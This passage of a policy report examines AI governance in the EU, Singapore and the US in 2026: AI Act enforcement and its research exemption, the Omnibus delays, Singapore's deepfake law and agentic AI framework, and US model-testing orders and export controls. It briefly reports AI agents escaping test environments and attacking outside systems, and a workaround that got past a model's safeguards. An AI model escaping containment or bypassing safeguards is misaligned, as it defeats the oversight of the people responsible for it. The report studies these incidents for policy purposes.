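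The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert by early December 2026. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November describes the panel's questions and plans for future work but mentions no alert. That is not surprising, since the panel was less than six months old and the companies had already reported the escapes. The Commission can use its powers without an alert, so one would have added little. The alert procedure will matter more when the panel sees a danger that officials have overlooked or would prefer to ignore, and nobody has yet tested it in those conditions.

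Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had asked questions but had not announced a formal investigation or a fine.

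Three non-profits, two MEPs and several researchers want it to go faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked for more capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, since the most demanding duties rely on those declarations. Their criticism is fair, given that 36 people check the work of some of the world's richest companies.

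Others worry about what the AI Office will neglect. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German MEP, wanted the office to avoid niche concerns and align its work with the EU's regulation of online platforms. Another MEP, Michael McNamara, warned that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American companies. With so few staff, the AI Office probably can't satisfy all of them, and after the summer's escapes it is likely to put cyberattacks and loss of control first.

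### The research exemption

The two investigations, if they open, may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this problem in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. Another article of the Act exempts research and testing before release from the whole law. Both escapes happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can impose penalties for them.

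People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act offers some support for that view, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But this duty applies to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these excludes research models before release.

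The answer may depend on whether and when each model went on sale. If a model escapes from a test in June and its developer starts selling it in August, the developer must have an adequate risk assessment from August on. An assessment that ignored the escape would be hard to defend, whatever the legal status of the test. If the model was already on sale when it escaped, the exemption would be a weak defence, because it applies only before release. The Commission's position is weakest if the developer only ever uses the model inside the company.

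That last case matters because developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. If an unreleased research model is not a general-purpose model in the Act's sense, the panel may also have no legal basis for an alert about it, even if its members know that the model is dangerous. Virkkunen maintained on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the Commission fines either company, the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to decide whether the rules are adequate.

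### The 2026 simplification package

While the Commission prepared to enforce the rules on models, the EU postponed other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that MEPs approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect in late July, days before the main requirements for high-risk systems were due to begin.

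SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, from a society for technology lawyers, sets out most of the new dates.

| Provision | Earlier date | Date after the package |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
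| National "sandboxes", in which firms test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The ban shows that a simplification law can also add rules. It covers systems designed to produce this material. Unlike the UK's new offence, it also covers general systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it because their developers have not taken reasonable precautions.

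Other changes loosened existing duties. Companies must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff do. The package also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance does not count as high-risk for that reason.

Supporters of the delay pointed out that companies normally show that they comply with EU product law by following technical standards, and that the standards for high-risk AI were late. Many of the national authorities and testing bodies that the Act relies on were late too. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to these delays. The EU had faced the same problem with its rules on medical devices, so legislators had some idea of what would follow.

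Critics saw a retreat from rights that the EU had only recently granted. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider digital package in November 2025, calling it a historic rollback. People wrongly rejected by recruitment software will have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protections, though existing discrimination and data protection laws still apply. The delay also favours companies that put off preparing over those that spent money to be ready on time. If legislators move a deadline once because standards are late, the companies that help write those standards have less reason to hurry.

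Both sides accept that the standards were late, but they disagree about who should bear the resulting risk. If the requirements had started on time, companies would have had to interpret broad legal terms on their own and might have got them wrong. Postponing the requirements moves the risk to the people the systems are used to assess. A short delay was defensible given how little guidance companies had. The package's fixed dates are harder to defend, because the requirements will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist, and companies could then argue again that they lack guidance.

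The package did not change the duties on the most powerful models, which suggests that legislators took the danger from those models more seriously, or at least that the code of practice had given developers the guidance that makers of high-risk systems lacked. But it gave the AI Office more work by making it solely responsible for many AI systems whose developers also built the underlying model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The preamble says that the Commission should give the office enough permanent, expert staff, subject to the EU's normal budget negotiations. Without extra funding, the officials who would have two weeks to judge an alert will also have to supervise these systems.

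## Singapore: a central foresight office and mostly voluntary AI rules

Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance for AI, which the government can change without a vote in Parliament. It published guidance on AI agents in January 2026 and revised it four months later. The EU took about eight months to postpone some deadlines in its AI Act, which is law. Singapore does sometimes legislate, and it moved quickly to outlaw faked videos of election candidates. It also has a foresight unit inside the Prime Minister's Office, so warnings should reach senior decision-makers easily.

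### How scans and scenarios reach ministries

Singapore's defence ministry began experimenting with scenario planning in the late 1980s. In 1995 the government opened a Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office to write scenarios for the whole government, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are*.

The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme followed in 2004, as part of the National Security Coordination Secretariat. Its staff use software to help them search large amounts of data for weak signals. Peter Ho, the former head of the civil service who later reviewed the COVID-19 response, says agencies wanted to think more systematically about a future in which "we were going to be surprised time and again" (Brunswick Group's *What are the odds*).

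Ho founded the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009 to study long-term questions and subjects that ministries might overlook. In 2015 the centre joined a new Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, which coordinates planning across government. The centre is small; its 2019 slides, *Foresight for Governance in Singapore*, list nine people working on futures.

The centre's largest product is a set of national scenarios, which officials renew every three to five years. For one round, a team of 80 from different agencies researched the forces likely to change Singapore, interviewed decision-makers about their hopes, fears and assumptions, and then wrote the scenarios. More than 8,000 officials took part in follow-up activities, and about 2,000 of them played a game based on the scenarios. According to *Whole-of government integrated risk management in Singapore* (Ng, 2013), scenario planning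 is also part of the annual planning and budget cycles. Ministries should therefore encounter it while deciding what to fund.

Between rounds, the centre's staff scan for "emerging strategic issues". For each issue, they ask the agencies concerned how ready they are, discuss it with a group of officials and revise their account of it several times. If the agencies are already responding, the staff drop the issue. Otherwise they present it to a network of deputy secretaries and pass it to the relevant agencies "for awareness". Permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in the ministries, sit on the centre's advisory board. These arrangements make it hard for a warning to go unread, but the slides don't mention any duty for agencies to reply.

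### Evidence of influence

In GovInsider's *Revealed*, Ho, who has run the system, calls getting horizon scanners taken seriously "a perennial problem". This is partly why the centre reports to the head of the civil service, which allows its staff to bring in other departments or direct them.

Lock Pin Chew, who led the scanning programme in 2013, told Brockmann (2013), in *Integrating Foresight into Policy*, that many officials thought foresight useful but were too busy with current work, and that managers committed staff only to projects they already found relevant. Chew saw a risk in this because the most valuable warnings often contradict what policymakers believe, and he thought those warnings needed support from the very top.

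OECD OPSI's *The Centre for Strategic Futures in Singapore*, a short case study, attributes much of the centre's impact to its central position. It also praises having officials work at the centre before they move elsewhere in government. But it does not name a policy that changed because of the centre's work.

The centre makes more specific claims in its own slides. It claims that a scan of genetic tests sold directly to consumers prompted the health ministry to explore stronger limits on insurers' use of genetic information. Another scan, "Faker news", led the law ministry to make sure that legislation on misinformation accounted for advances in video and audio editing, according to the centre. These claims are plausible, but the slides don't include the name of the legislation or what the ministry changed. The centre also lists measuring the value of foresight among its challenges.

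### From deepfakes to an election law

A committee of Singapore's Parliament had publicly given a similar warning in September 2018. Its *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* said that people could now make deepfakes, fake recordings of real people, fairly easily and cheaply. The committee had considered 169 written submissions and heard from 65 individuals and organisations. It recommended a law that would let the government disrupt a falsehood within hours.

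The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) came into force in 2019. It lets a minister order a correction notice or the removal of a false statement, including a deepfake. Singapore thus had a binding rule about a year after the committee's warning. The law ministry could have learned about deepfakes from the committee, the centre's scan or both, and no public record shows what the scan added.

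POFMA was less suitable for elections because its usual remedy leaves the falsehood online beside a correction, which many people who saw the original never read. By 2023, deepfakes of Singapore's leaders were circulating, including one in which Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, appeared to promote a cryptocurrency scheme (RSIS, *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence*, 2024). In January 2024, fake calls in President Biden's voice discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire.

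That spring, He Ting Ru, an opposition MP, asked what candidates could do if a deepfake appeared on polling day or the day before. The government's answer, reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Recourse for political candidates affected by deepfake or fake news* (2024), listed existing remedies. Candidates could go to the police, use the harassment law or complain to the platform. Election officials could also order the removal of any online election advertising published on those two days.

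Four months later the government decided that this was not enough. On 9 September it introduced the *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2024), which MPs backed unanimously on 15 October. The specific ban on deepfakes of candidates thus came six years after the committee's report but only five months after the MP's question.

As the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, explained to MPs (Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*), the law bans content that meets four conditions: it is online election advertising, it is digitally generated or altered, it shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, and it is realistic enough for some members of the public to reasonably believe it. The table applies the law to some examples, based on Teo's speeches.

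| Content posted during an election | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake audio of a candidate insulting voters | Yes | Meets all four conditions |
| Realistic image of a candidate at a charity event that never took place | Yes | Flattering fakes count too |
| The same image with an "AI-generated" label | Yes | Viewers may miss the label, or someone may remove it |
| Cartoon or obvious joke about a candidate | No | Few people would take it for a real event |
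| Fake video of a singer endorsing a candidate | No | It does not misrepresent the candidate's own words or actions |
| Fake audio sent to a family chat group | No | Private messages are exempt |

The ban lasts from the formal order for an election until polls close. A candidate who spots a fake declares it false to the returning officer, who runs the election. Officials then check the recording with detection software, and the returning officer can order its removal. A social media company that disobeys can be fined up to S$1 million. Anyone else who disobeys can be fined up to S$1,000, jailed for up to 12 months, or both. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration can be fined and can lose the seat.

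### The 2025 election and the critics

The law applied for the first time in the general election of May 2025 (Chelvan and Chan (2025), in *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*). A deepfake of Halimah Yacob, a former president, circulated around the time the election was called (Marketing-Interactive (2025)). Halimah was not a candidate, so the law did not protect her. MPs had raised this gap in 2024, asking about fake endorsements by celebrities and influencers. Teo replied that nobody could clearly define who was influential enough to protect (Teo (2024), in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*).

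Connected to India's *Singapore General Elections* mentions a surge of AI videos about the election on TikTok. Teo said afterwards that there had been no surge of malicious ones, and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voiceovers (Teo (2025), in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025*). She did not say whether the returning officer had ordered any removals under the new law. The absence of a malicious surge is weak evidence that the law worked, because the law may have deterred forgers or there may have been few to deter.

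The strongest free-expression objections predate this law. Civicus Monitor's *Fake news law proposal, another tool to crackdown on critics* (2018) attacked the select committee's plan. Such critics worry that a government with the power to declare statements false can use it against opponents. The election law is less open to abuse because it covers only digital fakes of candidates, and whether a candidate said something is usually a question of fact. Officials also do not have to judge whether a fake helps or harms the candidate.

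Teo expected platforms to respond to an order within hours, but mistaken removals may take longer to reverse. Someone whose genuine recording is removed can appeal to the returning officer and then ask a court to review the decision, though people may vote before the court rules. He Ting Ru supported the law but questioned its exemptions for news agencies and private messages (*Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill* (He, 2024)).

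### The framework for AI agents

Guidance on AI agents developed over a similar period without becoming law. By 2019 the Centre for Strategic Futures was studying AI ethics and governance, a subject that came out of its national scenarios. That January, the Personal Data Protection Commission published a Model AI Governance Framework for organisations that use AI. The government revised it in 2020 and added a companion for generative AI in 2024.

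Autonomous agents barely feature in the AI scenarios that a government futures team published in January 2025. The closest example is a delivery robot that malfunctions. *AI, Technology & Singapore* (2025), an article in the civil service journal ETHOS, describes scenarios in which lawyers and consultants lose their jobs to AI, a deepfake scam leads to a child's death, and foreign cloud companies limit the services they offer to countries that refuse to take sides between the US and China.

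A year later, on 22 January 2026, Singapore launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms, wrote it for every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them from others. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes it as the first of its kind and as building on the 2020 framework. No public record connects the framework with a particular scan.

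Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts. Organisations should assess and limit the risks at the outset, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users to act responsibly. A hypothetical shop that lets an agent handle refunds might deny the agent access to its payroll, require a manager to approve any refund over S$200, test the agent and log its actions, and tell customers how to reach a person.

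A shop that did none of this would not break any rule in the framework, because compliance is voluntary. It would still be legally accountable for what its agent did (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, 2026). A customer who lost money could sue, for example for breach of contract.

IMDA updated its framework for agentic AI on 20 May (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Two months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Guidance for organisations that deploy agents would have done little to prevent this, because the failure happened during a developer's test outside Singapore.

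### Between guidance and law

Singapore has no general AI law, but it has several ways to put pressure on companies. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) uses the term "quasi-regulation" for government influence on how businesses behave without formal rules. Officials develop guidance with companies and, in the process, learn what they might later require.

In 2022 IMDA launched AI Verify, which combines software tests with checks on how an organisation manages its AI, based on 11 principles such as transparency and fairness. A later tool, Project Moonshot, tests large language models. Both tools are voluntary, but if Parliament made testing compulsory, it would have methods that some companies had already tried.

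Financial firms have a stronger reason to follow their regulator's AI guidelines than other businesses have to follow the framework on agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses and supervises financial firms, has published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI. In November 2025 it also proposed fuller guidelines on AI risk, under which boards and senior managers would oversee how their firms use AI. Breaking the authority's guidelines is not an offence, but how well a firm follows them can affect the authority's assessment of the firm's risk.

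Existing laws also apply to some harms whether or not AI causes them. For example, threatening to distribute intimate images is a crime even if AI made the images. ETHOS's *Governing AI* (2025), which gives this example and sets out the official position, argues that passing AI laws too early could produce rules that do not work, and that updating existing laws may be better than replacing them. The government has not ruled out a general AI law.

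Ministers went further in the 2026 budget debate, promising to "progressively strengthen safeguards" for high-risk systems such as frontier models, according to Rajah & Tann's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026). The law firm's summary gives no date and no duty for developers. The cybersecurity measures in the same debate were much firmer. By the end of 2027, operators of the computer systems behind essential services must obtain the highest level of a national security certificate for other systems that support their business. That should help protect them from attacks by AI agents, but, like the UK's cyber bill, it places the duty on potential victims.

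Singapore's AI safety institute is not a regulator either. In May 2024 the government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with support from the digital ministry and IMDA. ETHOS describes the institute's job as research on trustworthy technology and on gaps in the science of AI safety, using Singapore's experience in testing. Being at a university should help it recruit researchers and work with foreign institutes. But its findings can change what a company has to do only if the ministry or IMDA acts on them.

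### The case for waiting

The best argument for Singapore's model comes from Collingridge, who favored decisions that are easy to reverse. IMDA can revise its framework on agents whenever it learns something new. Close contact with industry helps officials find out what companies can do. The government can also legislate quickly if guidance fails, as it did on deepfakes. Allen and colleagues consider this an important difference from countries where legislation is slower and more contested.

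That argument is more convincing for deepfakes than for agents. Officials had watched fakes disrupt elections abroad, they knew which conduct they wanted to ban, and they could give orders to platforms operating in Singapore. An AI agent, by contrast, could cause serious harm before anyone had drafted a bill. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) notes that even Singapore's existing tools against deepfakes often worked best after the harm had surfaced. It recommends faster reporting and stronger duties on platforms for the most dangerous uses, but not regulating the technology as a whole.

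In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (2025), Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that voluntary guidance is enough for risks to safety and security. Harjani thinks the debate has concentrated on unintended harms such as bias and neglected people who deliberately misuse or attack AI systems. Voluntary rules are particularly weak against such people, as they are in DNA screening, because an attacker can look for companies that ignore the rules. Harjani also observes that Singapore has avoided the debate about superintelligence and focused on problems it can deal with now.

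Outsiders have few ways to check whether companies follow the guidance. A firm that ignores it does not have to publish its reasons, and much of the evidence that the system works comes from the government that runs it. The government also wants companies to adopt AI quickly, and plans to let them deduct 400 per cent of qualifying AI spending from their taxable income, up to an annual cap (Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026)). A government can both promote and restrain a technology, but an independent body would be better placed to notice when one aim was undermining the other.

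Like the UK, Singapore has little legal power over the leading frontier developers, which are based abroad, so it has to trust safety decisions made elsewhere. *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) reports that the country also relies heavily on foreign AI experts. Allen and colleagues think Singapore's preference for soft, technical rules may partly reflect its need to stay on good terms with both the US and China.

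Larger countries would find the model hard to copy. Singapore is small, its officials and companies know one another, and one party has dominated its politics since independence. Waiting is less risky for a government that can pass a law in 36 days than for one that needs several years. That political dominance makes the speed possible, but it also worries critics of the falsehoods law because it lets the government pass bad laws just as quickly.

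## The US federal government: model testing and the 2026 executive order

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so federal policy on dangerous models consists mainly of executive orders, agreements with companies and instructions to officials. A president can put these in place faster than even Singapore's Parliament can pass a law, but the next president can withdraw them as quickly.

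### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Biden's order of October 2023, which briefly supported DNA screening, also used a 1950 law on defence production to make developers of the most powerful AI models share safety test results with the government. Soon afterwards the Commerce Department founded the AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. The institute could not demand access to a model, so it relied on agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

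President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and AGORA's database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now lists it as defunct. The reporting duty ended, but the institute continued, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff were to concentrate on demonstrable security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to examine both foreign and American models.

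CAISI's testers look for ways around a model's safeguards and report them to the developer, much as the UK's institute does. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the two institutes' work "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic has an interest in good relations with both governments, but it didn't have to credit their institutes.

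### Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to a limited group of organisations so they could look for weaknesses before attackers had similar tools.

The announcement changed minds in a White House that had promised to free AI from government constraints. By early May, officials were preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). One plan, for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government, was being developed before Mythos appeared, according to a source for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Mythos was a focusing event, like ChatGPT during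 the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and sped up work that had already begun.

On 5 May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need such versions because they learn little about whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to try. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Five leading developers had therefore agreed to testing, though no law required it.

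### What the June order says

The White House was ready for Trump to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May and had invited AI executives to attend. It abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), but Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

The first part of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military and civilian computer systems. It also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. Companies can choose whether to take part.

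The second part deals with the models. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, had to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

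- ask whether a model qualifies as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

News reports often misdescribe these terms. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*, a Techstrong.ai article, says developers must offer their models for testing. Breaking Defense (2026) correctly calls the framework voluntary but counts the 30 days back from publication. The order counts them back from when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

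The difference could give testers much more time. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, officials could begin testing on 1 September, two months before the public release. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, testing would begin on 2 October, when the banks already had the model. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions an earlier draft with a 90-day review.

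The order also states that nothing in its section on models authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval, so a developer can refuse to take part without breaking any rule.

The order specifies very little about what should happen after a bad test result. If the NSA found that a model could help someone shut down a power grid, its director could designate the model as covered, and officials could share the assessment with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The developer would not have to fix the model or delay its release, and officials would not have to tell Congress, allied governments or the public. The classified tests cover only cyber abilities, so the order creates no comparable process for biological weapons or loss of control.

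The clearinghouse may do more good than the model reviews. Once a company has repaired a flaw in its software, attackers can no longer use that flaw, even with a model that a foreign developer would never submit to the NSA.

The order does not name CAISI, which already had testing agreements with the main developers. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that some officials wanted the traditional national security agencies in charge. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, CAISI would continue to test models for other parts of government, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

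### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, before the voluntary framework existed. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went to the public.

Three days later, a government directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

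The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround, which Amazon and five other companies found, opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it revealed only routine defensive work. The Amazon report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says that every model it tested could reproduce it, including much weaker ones. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, but its comparison is specific enough for someone with the report to check, while the government published neither the directive nor its reasons.

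Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic did not keep its commitments, according to the Techstrong.ai article. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved customers.

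The directive probably rested on a 2018 export control law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China. Applying one to every foreign national, including those living in the US, was unprecedented.

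The government responded to a warning with a legally binding order within days of the model's release. But the order applied to only one company, lasted 18 days, and set no general standard for other developers. Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. Because the government had not published its reasons, it could not easily disprove this.

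### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. The next day it presented the document to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reconstructs the framework's contents from the accounts of people at the meetings. A covered model must be closed, with unpublished weights, and must combine state-of-the-art capabilities with national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Staff from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. The White House encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they intended to release.

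Testing a nearly finished model gives officials an accurate picture of what the public will get, but it leaves less time to fix problems. It also misses dangers that arise during development, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test a few weeks earlier. The framework had no process for companies to report such incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

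The exclusion of open models is harder to assess because the administration has not publicly explained it. Dangerous new abilities will probably appear in closed models first. But Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June only because the model was closed, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open models once their abilities are dangerous enough.

### The September accord and the task force

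On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

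The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads this task force. It had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines:

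| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan for technical controls in areas such as cyber and biological security |
| End of January 2027 | Set minimum standards for internal controls |
| January 2027 | Hold board reviews |

The dates for the plan and the control standards come from the Chinese news site CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), and the January board reviews from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Under the schedule, companies also hire auditors a month before they have to agree on minimum standards, so some auditors may begin work without a shared standard for what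 is adequate.

After the order on terminology, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. In November the Associated Press reported that its staff had been told to answer informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). This arrangement could get warnings to decision-makers sooner. But the White House also wants the industry to grow quickly, so testers may hesitate to send it findings that would delay an American model.

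By December 2026 the federal government had four ways to learn about a dangerous model or respond to one.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who sees the results | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's agreements | CAISSI staff | The developer and federal agencies; public reports reportedly paused in June | The developer decides what to repair |
| June order | Several agencies, using classified tests | Officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The NSA may designate the model as covered |
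| September accord | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | A committee of the company's board | The board should make sure the company fixes the problem |
| Export controls | No set tester | The Commerce Department and the company | The department can restrict foreign nationals' access |

Only export controls allow the government to override a developer, and they are the only arrangement of the four that does not include testing.

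### Companies usually knew first

As far as the public record shows, a company found the danger before the federal government did in each of the main episodes of 2026. Anthropic discovered what Mythos could do. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic had spent thousands of hours looking for such weaknesses before the release, with help from the US government, the UK's institute and private testers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had reached beyond their test environments. Federal testers may have made important discoveries that remain secret, so the public record probably understates their contribution.

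Companies can study a model from the first days of training, while the government sees it weeks before release at best. They also employ many of the people who know how to test models. As a result, the first steps of early warning now happen largely inside private firms, and officials depend on those firms to pass on what they find.

Anthropic did so with Mythos, and gave up immediate sales by holding the model back. It also gained from the announcement, since warning that a model is dangerously good at something also advertises it. Companies have less reason to volunteer a warning that makes them look careless. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account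 is right, employees detected the risk in good time, but their managers did not act on the warnings or pass them on, and no government tester would have seen them.

The accord's board committees might help with that problem, because auditors and safety teams could reach directors without going through the executives in charge of a product. But directors have a duty to the company's shareholders, and Mascellino's summary mentions no requirement to report serious findings to the government. A legal duty to report incidents and protection for employees who speak up would address the problem more directly.

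The Amazon report shows that companies can also find problems in one another's models. It is unclear how the report reached the government. Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. An informal route worked this time, but another researcher who finds a problem may not know whom to contact.

### Secrecy and publication

Officials have good reasons to keep some test results and questions secret. A report that a model found a flaw in widely used banking software would help thieves until the banks fixed it. If developers knew the government's exact test questions, they could train models to do well on them without making the models safer. Companies may also share more with testers who can keep their trade secrets confidential.

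These arguments apply to unrepaired flaws and to the tests themselves, but much less to general findings or to the rules of the process. The UK's institute publishes trends in cyber abilities without explaining how to carry out attacks. CAISI could wait until a flaw is fixed before publishing, as the Microsoft researchers did with the flaw in DNA screening. It could also commit to publishing a summary after a fixed period unless officials gave a specific reason for delay. Downloadable models catch up with closed ones within months, so secrecy about what a closed model can do soon loses much of its value.

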